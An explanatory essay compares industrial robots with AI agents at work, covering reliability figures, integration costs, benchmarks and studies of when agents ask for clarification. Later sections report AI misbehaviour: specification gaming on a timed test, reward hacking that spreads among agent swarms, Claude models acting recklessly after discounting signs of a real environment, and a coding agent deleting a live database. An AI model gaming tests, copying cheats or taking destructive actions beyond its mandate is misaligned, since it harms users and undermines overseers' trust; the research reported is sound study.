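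Such a long run is informative even though it covers only one shift. If the true failure rate were higher than about one in 760, the robot would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finishing without an error. However, Xinhua doesn't say what the tasks were, and a company is more likely to publicize its best shift than an ordinary one. The result is also weak evidence that the robot can handle dust, worn parts or a change of supplier, which may take weeks to cause trouble.

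Another G2 cut screw threads in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker had taken about 18 seconds per cycle and the robot took as little as 12.9, so at its best it could make about 40 percent more parts an hour. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that a BMW vice president said in August 2026 that the company's humanoids were "still slower than humans". But BMW's robots had many more ways to lose time, because they had to walk, take components out of containers and load them onto trolleys, while the G2 worked at one station.

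### Whether the range of tasks has widened

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and handling a pipette, but the published factory trial covered only one task.

The factory jobs are also similar. Figure's robots loaded sheet metal and later moved components to trolleys. Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* describes an earlier test at Mercedes-Benz's Berlin site, in which Apollo carried components and helped workers on the line. Hyundai plans to have its robots organize parts for assembly workers. Nearly all of these jobs involve picking something up and putting it somewhere else, which factory robots have done for decades.

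Robots have changed more in how much disorder they can handle within a job. Apollo can find brackets in a random pile. In Chinese clothing factories, robots from the company Aitu separate soft pieces of fabric, the sort of material that Tesla's mat-placing robot could not handle. Aitu reports that they succeed 97 percent of the time and that more than 98 percent of the resulting sewing passes inspection. At those rates, about 95 percent of attempts end in an acceptable seam. Despite the failures, Aitu expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months.

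But the 97 percent figure applies to one type of fabric and one product category. A robot that has learned to handle one material may struggle with another. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the company's robots perform individual steps well but cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

Robots have, in principle, become better at responding to failures. According to Parada, the reasoning model can correct a failed step, and DeepMind tests whether the model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help. If this works reliably in a factory, the robot could handle some situations nobody listed in advance. It would still have to recognize something was wrong, and a worker would have to be nearby to answer. None of the companies has published how often its robots asked for help or how long people took to respond.

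### Teaching is getting cheaper faster than testing

Developers say learning will reduce the cost of engineering each new task. Their best evidence is that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind (2025) had already found that when it taught tasks to only one kind of robot, two other kinds could also do them.

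These results are about moving skills to a new robot body, but a small manufacturer usually wants to give the robot it already has a new job. The figures suggest that this could become quick too, if the new job resembles something the model has practised. At two minutes each, 200 demonstrations would take less than seven hours.

Testing may take much longer than the demonstrations. To be reasonably sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. A robot that fails at a rate of exactly one in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of such a run. At one attempt a minute, the test takes 50 hours, more than seven times as long. With a conventional program, the engineer can read each step and knows that changing one position won't affect the others. Retraining a policy on a new part may change how it handles the old ones,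 so she may have to test those again.

Developers are also collecting some of the training data themselves. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a site in Austin where Apptronik collects training data with Google DeepMind. At a centre in the Chinese city of Cixi, 40 robots practise in mock-ups of workplaces from nine local industries. The centre expects more than 90 hours of useful training a day, or a little over two hours per robot, which suggests that physical data accumulates slowly.

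The economic argument for these centres is good because a developer can spread their cost across everyone who uses the model, while an integrator who programs a workcell for one customer can't reuse much of that work. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google already has more than 100 trusted testers. Each factory still has to pay for its own layout, safety assessment and connection to its computers. Xinhua mentions that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards makes this work more expensive.

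### The argument about hands

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded Rethink Robotics, argues that humanoids will not become dexterous by learning mainly from video, because people rely heavily on touch, which video doesn't record. DeepMind's July 2026 results offer some support for this. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the rates for Apollo's five-fingered hands, and Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives those for a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

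| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Tying a trash bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
| Inserting parts precisely | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Sorting tools into kits | Two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
| General picking and placing | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |

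Brooks would expect the difference between the two bulb tasks. A bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, but to screw one in, a person turns it gently and feels whether the thread has caught. The difference may also have other causes, including the amount of training data for each task.

DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 has success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than the previous model, depending on the task. Even if the new model doubled the rate for screwing in a bulb, it would still fail more than one time in four.

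The gripper results are harder for Brooks to explain. Precise insertion seems to need touch, yet a two-fingered gripper managed it almost nine times in ten. Aitu's robots also handle fabric well, a task Lou compares to picking up tofu. Robots can evidently learn some delicate jobs when the material and the motion stay much the same. Brooks's argument is stronger when applied to the general dexterity that would let one robot move freely among many jobs.

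Manufacturers may not need that dexterity or a humanoid. Ben Armstrong of MIT told The New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. GM is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs. At Mercedes-Benz, the cheapest solution might be for the supplier to deliver the brackets in order, though someone at the supplier would then have to sort them.

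### A rollout that depends on the trials

GXO, a company that runs warehouses for other businesses, has made its plans for humanoids conditional on measured results. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the two companies have agreed to start testing Apptronik's Apollo robot in 2027 on picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. They will judge each use against agreed measures of productivity, safety and operations. If the results are good enough, they intend to introduce up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027.

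GXO will get the robots as a service, so it should risk less than if it bought them. The agreement also lets it reject one use of the robots and keep another, as Boeing did when it kept robots on the 777's middle section and removed them from the other two sections.

The number of interventions will matter more as the fleet grows. Suppose each robot makes one attempt a minute and each failure takes two minutes of a person's time. Then 1,000 robots would need 80 people to handle failures at a 96 percent success rate, but only two at 99.9 percent.

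## AI agents at work in software and offices

A warehouse with 1,000 robots has to budget for people to handle their failures. An office that uses AI agents needs such people too. In 2025, most firms kept the work of handling failures predictable by letting an agent do very little before a person checked the result.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. They focused on 86 survey responses about systems in use or in a pilot. The agents worked in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services, and most were meant to save people time.

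One agent prepares requests for an insurer to approve a patient's treatment. It looks up what the policy covers, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each step, but its developers fixed the steps and their order, much as the controller in Andresen's cell fixed the order in which the robot and mill worked. Sixteen of the 20 teams worked this way. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

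In the survey, 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent took fewer than five. A step might be a search or a change to a file. These stops probably include routine approvals, so the figures reflect how much freedom developers gave the agents, not how often the agents went wrong. Small error rates compound over a long run, as they do along a line of linked stations, and short runs limit this. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time and never notices its errors completes ten steps correctly 74 percent of the time, but fifty steps only 22 percent of the time.

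Experts, operators or users also validated the output of 74 percent of the systems, while 52 percent used another model as a judge and 42 percent used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review its verdicts. Some sent answers with low confidence scores to an expert and rechecked a random sample of the rest. Sampling is a slow way to find errors. If ten wrong answers receive high scores and an expert rechecks a random 5 percent of the high-scoring answers, she has about a 40 percent chance of seeing any of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

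The percentages are rough, because only 60 people answered the question about steps and only 31 answered the one about checking. Teams whose agents had failed had little reason to take part, and the models of 2025 are now well out of date. But *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reported on 12 companies and found that they were still cautious. On a scale of adoption from 0 to 5, seven were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents drafted documentation, reviewed code or analysed faults, and people or tests checked the output before anything else depended on it.

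### Fitting an agent into an office

Agents take work to integrate too. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built the software around the model themselves, partly because it had to connect to their firms' own systems and data. For five of the teams, older systems and existing security rules limited what the agent could do or where the firm could use it.

The teams placed limits on their agents, much like the fence around a robot. One agent investigates faults in a company's running software and writes reports for the engineers, but it cannot change that software. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but they also leave the last step to a person.

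Replacing the model can undo some of this work. Developers adjust their instructions and checks to one model's behavior, and these may stop working with a newer, more capable model. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. A factory would have a similar problem if it bought a better robot arm and the stored positions no longer fitted.

The teams considered the cost of running the models negligible compared with the wages of the experts who would otherwise do the work. Most of the expense therefore presumably comes from preparation and checking, just as most of the cost of a workcell comes from things other than the robot. In regulated fields, preparation included months of collecting and labelling data, because there were no public examples to test the agent on.

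### Writing down how the office works

A coding agent learns a great deal about programming in training, but it doesn't learn the rules that one company's staff have agreed informally. Programmers therefore write instruction files, plain text documents that an agent reads before it starts a task. A file might give the command that runs the tests, name a folder that nobody may edit, and point to the function the project already uses for dates. In other offices, developers put similar information into the prompt, the text that goes to the model with every request.

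According to Pan and colleagues, people wrote the prompts for 79 percent of the deployed agents, with a model's help in more than half of those cases. About half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words. A few exceeded 10,000 tokens, typically for customer-facing agents that needed many rules about what to avoid.

Some know-how is easier to record as examples than to define. A personnel specialist who can't define a tactful answer can still recognize one. Teams in personnel, infrastructure and data analysis started with a set of questions and approved answers, collected the questions users later asked, and had experts extend the set. The examples also serve as a test whenever someone changes the prompt or the model.

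An instruction file can also be less exact than a robot program. "Reuse existing code where it makes sense" would be useless to a welding robot, but an agent can often work out what makes sense in a particular case. Polanyi's pupil carried out his teacher's incomplete instructions in the same way.

It is harder to know whether a given instruction helps. At NUMMI, teams timed a method before they made it the standard. A firm could likewise run 50 tasks with the file and 50 without it. But with groups that small, chance alone typically moves the difference in success rates by about 9 or 10 percentage points, so the firm could easily miss a real improvement from 60 to 70 percent, or see one that isn't there. To measure a gain of that size reliably, it would need several hundred tasks in each group. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks. They relied on user feedback, monitoring,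 and trying two versions side by side, so evidence that particular instructions work is bound to be limited.

### What people add when an agent gets stuck

*Atria Dawn* (2026) gives a better idea of what written tasks leave out. Its subtitle, *The Dawn of Agentic Superintelligence*, gives no sign of a bias against agents. The researchers asked people who had worked with agents to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. In 76 percent of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, the work moved forward because a person intervened, and in 23 percent the agent recovered without help.

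People mostly supplied information. In 35 percent of the tasks they added context or clarified what they wanted, and in another 35 percent they diagnosed the problem or suggested a different method. They edited part of the work themselves in only 3 percent and took it over in fewer than 1 percent. This division of labour is seldom possible with robots. A worker who sees a bent bracket usually has to straighten it, because telling the robot would not help.

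A clarification might belong in the instruction file if the same question will come up again. Many questions probably won't, because they concern what one person wanted on one day. The figures also depend on memory, and people may remember the problems they solved better than those the agent handled without their noticing.

Among 627 agent tasks with a known outcome, people used the main output in some form 96 percent of the time, but 56 percent of the outputs went through substantial revision first. The AI made three quarters of those revisions after a person gave feedback.

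Delegating a task to an AI agent can save a lot of time, even when an employee has to check the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes two hours by hand. The employee spends 10 minutes writing the request and 20 minutes checking the result. In 56 percent of cases, she spends another 15 minutes on feedback and a second check. Her average is then about 38 minutes. If the first check takes 90 minutes because she has to redo the analysis, the average rises to about 108 minutes, and she saves only about 12.

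When a person steps in also matters, especially in live work such as customer service, where a correction can come too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba in which human supervisors could take over customer service chats from an AI agent. Supervisors who took over before a customer was thoroughly annoyed could partly prevent the service from getting worse. The benefit also depended on how the agent had failed and how much effort the supervisor then made.

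Participants in *Agentic AI in Industry* feared losing track of their own software because agents produced code faster than people could review it. These programmers could lose awareness without leaving their desks, unlike the Dutch cobot operators, who lost it by walking away. As Bainbridge would have expected, the programmers would then be badly prepared to take over.

### A bug fix that passes its tests

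Software is one of the few kinds of office work in which a machine can check much of the result, but an agent can pass that check without doing the job.

Suppose a library's software puts the wrong date on overdue notices when a loan runs past New Year. A librarian reports the problem in emailed notices. An agent finds the faulty line, corrects it, adds a test and runs all the project's tests, which pass. The change then goes to the project's maintainer, who decides what becomes part of the software.

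The maintainer sees that the same bug exists in a second piece of code, which produces printed notices. She also notices that the agent wrote a new date function although the project already has one, and that the agent's new test would have passed before the fix. She rejects the change. The librarian had mentioned only emails, but any experienced programmer on the project would have looked for the same bug elsewhere.

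METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, measured how often software maintainers would reject AI-written code that passes automatic tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with such tests. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions.

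METR doesn't treat these rejections as a limit on what the agents could do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt, while a human programmer would have read the maintainer's comments and tried again. Given how often agents in *Atria Dawn* revised their work after feedback, many of the rejected changes may have needed only another round. But the maintainer would have had to write the comments, and a score based on tests doesn't count her time.

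Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers often wrote the tests to check for one specific change rather than any acceptable solution. In the library's case, a test that checks for a function with a particular name would reject a valid fix that used another name.

The coding company Cognition has tried to write down what maintainers want. In June, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the company's benchmark, which tests whether a maintainer would accept a change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and stricter standards. More than 20 experienced developers built tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. Specifying how to judge one change therefore took a developer at least a working week, even for software they already knew well.

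Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores zero. Others check thoroughness, such as whether the agent fixed a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentioned only one place. The library's agent would have failed that criterion. The developers also had to correct their own reference solutions. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and review often found rare cases that the original had handled badly. Maintainers' acceptance is a better test than a few automatic checks, but maintainers also miss things.

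Claude Opus 5.5 came first in the October results with 45.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. These are average scores, not shares of accepted changes. Since no solution can score more than 100 percent, Fable must have passed the blocking criteria in at least 49 percent of its attempts, and probably somewhat more.

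Stricter criteria also widened the gap between the models. On the previous version of the benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5, a difference of about 7 points. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon fell to 26.3 percent, 19 points behind Opus 5.5. A firm that chose between them by the older scores might have expected its programmers to do about the same amount of correcting with either model.

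### Tasks of up to 27 hours

These scores may seem to conflict with METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

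The 27 hours are how long the work would take a person, and the agent may need much less time. On tasks of that length, the agent fails as often as it succeeds. A simple version of the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls. If h is 27 hours and b is, for illustration, 1, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 99 percent figure is more relevant to a plant manager who wants 500 good loads in a row.

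*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

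Some tenfold increases in AI time horizons are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive, because they lie in the range where difficulty rises faster.

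The tasks behind the 27-hour figure have answers that a program can check, so someone has already defined success. METR also tested models on tasks without such answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues say that models are improving on this kind of work too, but from a lower starting point.

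Results from ordinary offices are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch is only one employer, and others might have accepted less.

OpenAI has measured its own researchers' use of agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in a November follow-up, agents finished 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours without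 human help. They succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

If agents finish a little under half of such tasks unaided, their horizon for unaided work at OpenAI is probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that METR's method would give task lengths, at an 80 percent success rate, 33 and 41 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. These estimates come from another index, not from METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

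Part of the gap comes from what counts as success. A researcher may interrupt an agent because she has changed her mind, or because giving a hint is quicker than waiting for it to find its own mistake. The task then no longer counts as unaided, even if the agent would have finished it alone. *Atria Dawn* notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one intervention. The rest probably comes from details that METR's task descriptions include and a colleague's request leaves out.

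### Passing a test without doing the job

Specifying a task more completely also carries a risk, because it tells the agent exactly what the test will measure. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of a program for comparing networks. The instructions cover even small details, such as which kinds of labels the program must accept. They also describe a hidden test, which will time one function on random networks of 300 points with five connections each and require it to run at least 5,000 times faster than the original.

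An agent could meet that target with a method that is fast on such networks and slow on all others. The separate correctness check wouldn't catch this, since slow answers can be correct. That would be specification gaming, though a programmer under pressure might do the same and consider it optimization. If the instructions didn't mention the kind of network, the agent would have more reason to make the program fast in general, but it might also miss the target because it lacked that information.

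Agents can pick up such tricks from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they went on cheating in new tasks.

Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating, perhaps because they could still learn the method from it. A supervisor who rejects bad work in a log that all the agents read may therefore be spreading the idea, although the same message would discourage most human colleagues.

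In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If each honest neighbour of a cheating agent has a 44 percent chance of copying it, a cheating agent with three honest neighbours produces 1.3 new cheats on average, and cheating spreads. Some agents may have had several cheating neighbours, in which case each neighbour has less influence. Defects at the car plant that Levitt and his co-authors studied spread far less and died out.

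Vaid's experiments show that agents will copy a cheat, but not how often an agent in an ordinary office would cheat without one to copy. A firm with a single agent and a careful reviewer faces less risk than one that runs hundreds of agents and accepts any work that passes its tests. The short runs in Pan and colleagues' study probably also limited cheating, since an agent that stops after five steps has few chances to find a weakness in its test.

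A task description can also be wrong about where the agent is working. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Their actions affected real organizations. The models saw signs that their surroundings were real, but discounted those signs and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

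Boeing's robots could not recognize a crooked panel, whereas the Claude models had the evidence but gave it too little weight. An instruction to stop if anything looks real might have helped, but an agent that explains away the signs will conclude that the instruction doesn't apply. Someone also has to test the connection before the agent starts, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, just as a robot's light curtain doesn't depend on the robot's program.

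## Do the factory lessons apply to general AI agents?

Boeing's robots and the Claude models each acted on a false description of their surroundings, but it is debatable whether the factory cases are a good guide to agents. Agents may repeat the robots' failures because every instruction leaves something out, or they may avoid them because a general model can work out what an instruction means. It may also be that incentives, authority and haste caused the failures, and that better specifications would have made little difference.

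### Every instruction leaves something out

Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Both sides understand, without saying so, that the farmer doesn't have to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten peas. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a legal scholar, uses this example to argue that people who set goals for AI systems face the same problem as people who write contracts.

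A complete contract would set out what the worker receives for every action in every situation. People routinely can't write one, because they fail to foresee some situations and spelling out the others takes time. They may also leave out a condition because no court could check it, or because they want to decide later, when they expect to know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find much the same causes behind faulty reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour in training, and call such faults "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

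Contracts leave things out, but they work because courts, customs and shared understanding fill the gaps. If a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and its reward depends only on the boxes, it will knock over a vase that someone puts in its path. A person whose contract doesn't mention vases either will walk around it, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A longer contract wouldn't work as well, because the right rule depends on the circumstances. A rule that protects vases would be wrong if the boxes held equipment for badly injured patients, but right again if the patients considered the vase sacred.

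Employees can show how much judgment they normally add to their instructions by withholding it. In a work-to-rule, they follow every rule exactly in order to slow production, as two unions did at the phone company Verizon in 2003. Labor Notes' *Working to Rule Builds Pressure from Within* (2005), by the technician and union steward Pam Galpern, quotes the instruction "Never use your own judgment—ask!" from a fact sheet for workers.

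Technicians started each day with a 20-minute safety check of their trucks. If a fault was far from the customer's home, they drove to the customer to give the update the company wanted, then drove back to the fault. They now fetched a special hammer to install the cable rings that Verizon suggested placing every 18 inches on brick walls, which they had often left out before. For slightly tricky jobs, they called a manager and waited.

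Galpern gives no figures for lost output, and the unions also ran a public campaign, so it is hard to tell how much the tactic contributed to what she calls a "defensive victory". Call-centre staff found it harder to use because supervisors already scheduled every minute of their day. Some of the technicians' usual shortcuts, such as skipping the truck check or working in poor light, saved time but made the work less safe. An agent that learned the job by watching them would have learned those shortcuts too.

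The Los Angeles Times' *Workers at Caterpillar Lost a Battle, but the War Goes On* describes a union plan to use the same tactic in Caterpillar's factories, where workers would do only what written company rules required. They had worked there for 24 years on average, so they presumably knew a great deal that the rules left out.

English judges have treated this kind of obedience as a breach of contract. In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, a 1972 case about a work-to-rule on the railways, Lord Denning held that employees who set out to disrupt a business break their contracts, even though nobody had written that term down. He said it was no answer to say "I am only obeying the rule book". According to Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited [2002] IRLR 810*, a note from a law firm's trade union practice, the judgment hampered British unions for the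 next thirty years.

If somebody has to fill the gaps separately in each workplace, AI should spread slowly, as robots have among small manufacturers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect slow adoption in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, they distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a new language model is an invention, turning it into a legal research tool is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In slides on the essay, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products and warns that we can't tell from tests of a model whether a product is useful.

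*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technology. That seems right. Regulation or habit may make a law firm slow to adopt a tool even if the tool needs hardly any integration, so slow adoption is weak evidence that agents share the robots' integration problem.

The comparison with contracts can also support the opposite conclusion. The person carrying boxes did the job well with incomplete instructions, so such instructions don't have to cause failures. The robot in the example had only its reward to guide it, whereas a general model has been trained on a great deal of writing about how people feel about broken vases. It has no wages to lose, but it may still go around the vase because it learned from people who would. However, it can't learn from general text that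 these particular boxes hold urgent medical equipment.

### What happened to Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor brought tacit knowledge into the debate about automation under the name Polanyi's paradox. Tacit knowledge limited what older computers could do, because a programmer had to specify every step and exception. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI, which learns from examples, is "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" but "does not respect rules", which older computers followed faultlessly.

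An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, uses the phrase "Polanyi's revenge" for a side effect of this success: developers now train systems on huge amounts of data even for tasks that people know how to explain. For instance, an integrator can keep a robot out of one corner of a workcell with a line of code. Teaching the robot that limit through hundreds of demonstrations would be slower and less certain to work.

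In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) go further than Autor and argue that machines now have tacit knowledge of their own. (Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist, but OpenAI did not support the paper.) Their main example is Giuseppe, an AI system that the company NotCo built to imitate animal products with plants. An early recipe for milk contained dill, which turned the milk green. Giuseppe had found useful properties in dill but had not accounted for its color, a problem obvious to anyone in the kitchen.

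NotCo's chefs and food scientists then made, tasted and corrected Giuseppe's recipes, more than 100 a month by 2021, and the company fed their judgments back into the system. Giuseppe eventually led them to a successful combination of pineapple and cabbage, and no chef had to define the taste of milk. NotCo can also copy what Giuseppe has learned into another company's system at little cost, whereas the German worker who could hear when a machine was failing could not pass that skill on to a newcomer.

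A general language model is unlikely to suggest green milk, because people who write about milk so often take its colour for granted. It can also start a new task after reading a sentence, whereas the Dutch manufacturer of ship doors often decided that preparing its cobot for a new product wasn't worth the trouble. The model may still miss something that only one company's staff take for granted, but unlike a welding robot, it can ask them.

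### How often agents ask

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use this ability. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions for a folder. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions). Each model-harness pair attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

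On three of the harnesses, agents asked a question in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of the runs with incomplete requests. On the fourth, they asked in 26.6 percent. The results for complete requests and for those with something missing were as follows:

| Request | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
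| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents given no goal did better than the table suggests, because nobody answered their questions and an agent that sensibly asked and waited was counted as not finishing. Huang and colleagues estimate that success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent if every question had been answered with complete instructions. When the restrictions were missing instead, it would have risen only from zero to 3.2 percent. An agent has some chance of noticing that it doesn't know what to produce, but a missing restriction can be harder to notice because the request can look normal without it.

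The zero is also a harsh result, because the agents had tools that broke the unstated rules and could only guess what those rules were. A new employee who hadn't been told the rules might also have opened a forbidden file. When the request stated the restrictions, agents followed them in nearly 99 percent of runs, so Autor's remark that AI doesn't respect rules is no longer very accurate.

Mistakes matter more when agents look after live software, where they delete old files, restart services and redirect traffic. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 requests for such work. They varied how clearly a request stated the action, how clearly it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs, depending on the model and harness. When they acted, they changed the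 wrong thing or more than necessary in 56 to 68 percent of cases, or 27 to 46 percent of all runs.

How precisely the request identified the object mattered most. When the request named the object exactly, 68 percent of the agents' actions were correct and no broader than necessary. At the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" fitted several objects, only 9 percent were.

An agent shouldn't ask every time either, because questions take up people's time. According to *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, agents lack a robust way to ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. If p is the chance that a guess is wrong, L the time lost to a wrong guess and c the time a question takes, an agent should ask when p × L is greater than c. Suppose it is 90 percent sure which folder the user means, and a question takes two minutes of her time.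 If a wrong guess takes ten minutes to undo, guessing loses one minute on average, so the agent should guess. But if a wrong guess destroys 40 hours of work, the average loss is four hours, and the agent should ask.

The agents that Ji and colleagues tested asked for clarification more often when several objects fitted the description, but the damage a mistake could do hardly affected whether they acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0 percent when it would spread to shared or live systems.

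Some agents keep acting without usable instructions. In a test described in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's task description with "xxxx" but kept the record of its earlier actions. Some agents remarked that the task was missing but took another step anyway.

Training can improve this. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases. If half of the instructions were vague, it also asked unnecessary questions for about 18 percent of the clear ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 incomplete software tasks, warns that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result. People also tire of questions. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve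 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission.

### Stopping or carrying on

An engineer used to working with robots might still prefer a machine that can't guess, because a caged robot usually stops when its assumptions fail, while an agent may continue on a wrong guess.

Factory robots don't always stop when something is wrong. Tesla's mat-placing robot stopped the line, but Andresen's mill would have started cutting without a cube, and Boeing's robots went ahead and drilled. A fixed program stops only if the failure jams the machine or trips a sensor that somebody thought to install. The robot's main advantage is that it can do little else, whereas an agent that misunderstands its task can do anything its access allows. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which a coding agent was reportedly working on a test system at the company PocketOS when it deleted the live database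 and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

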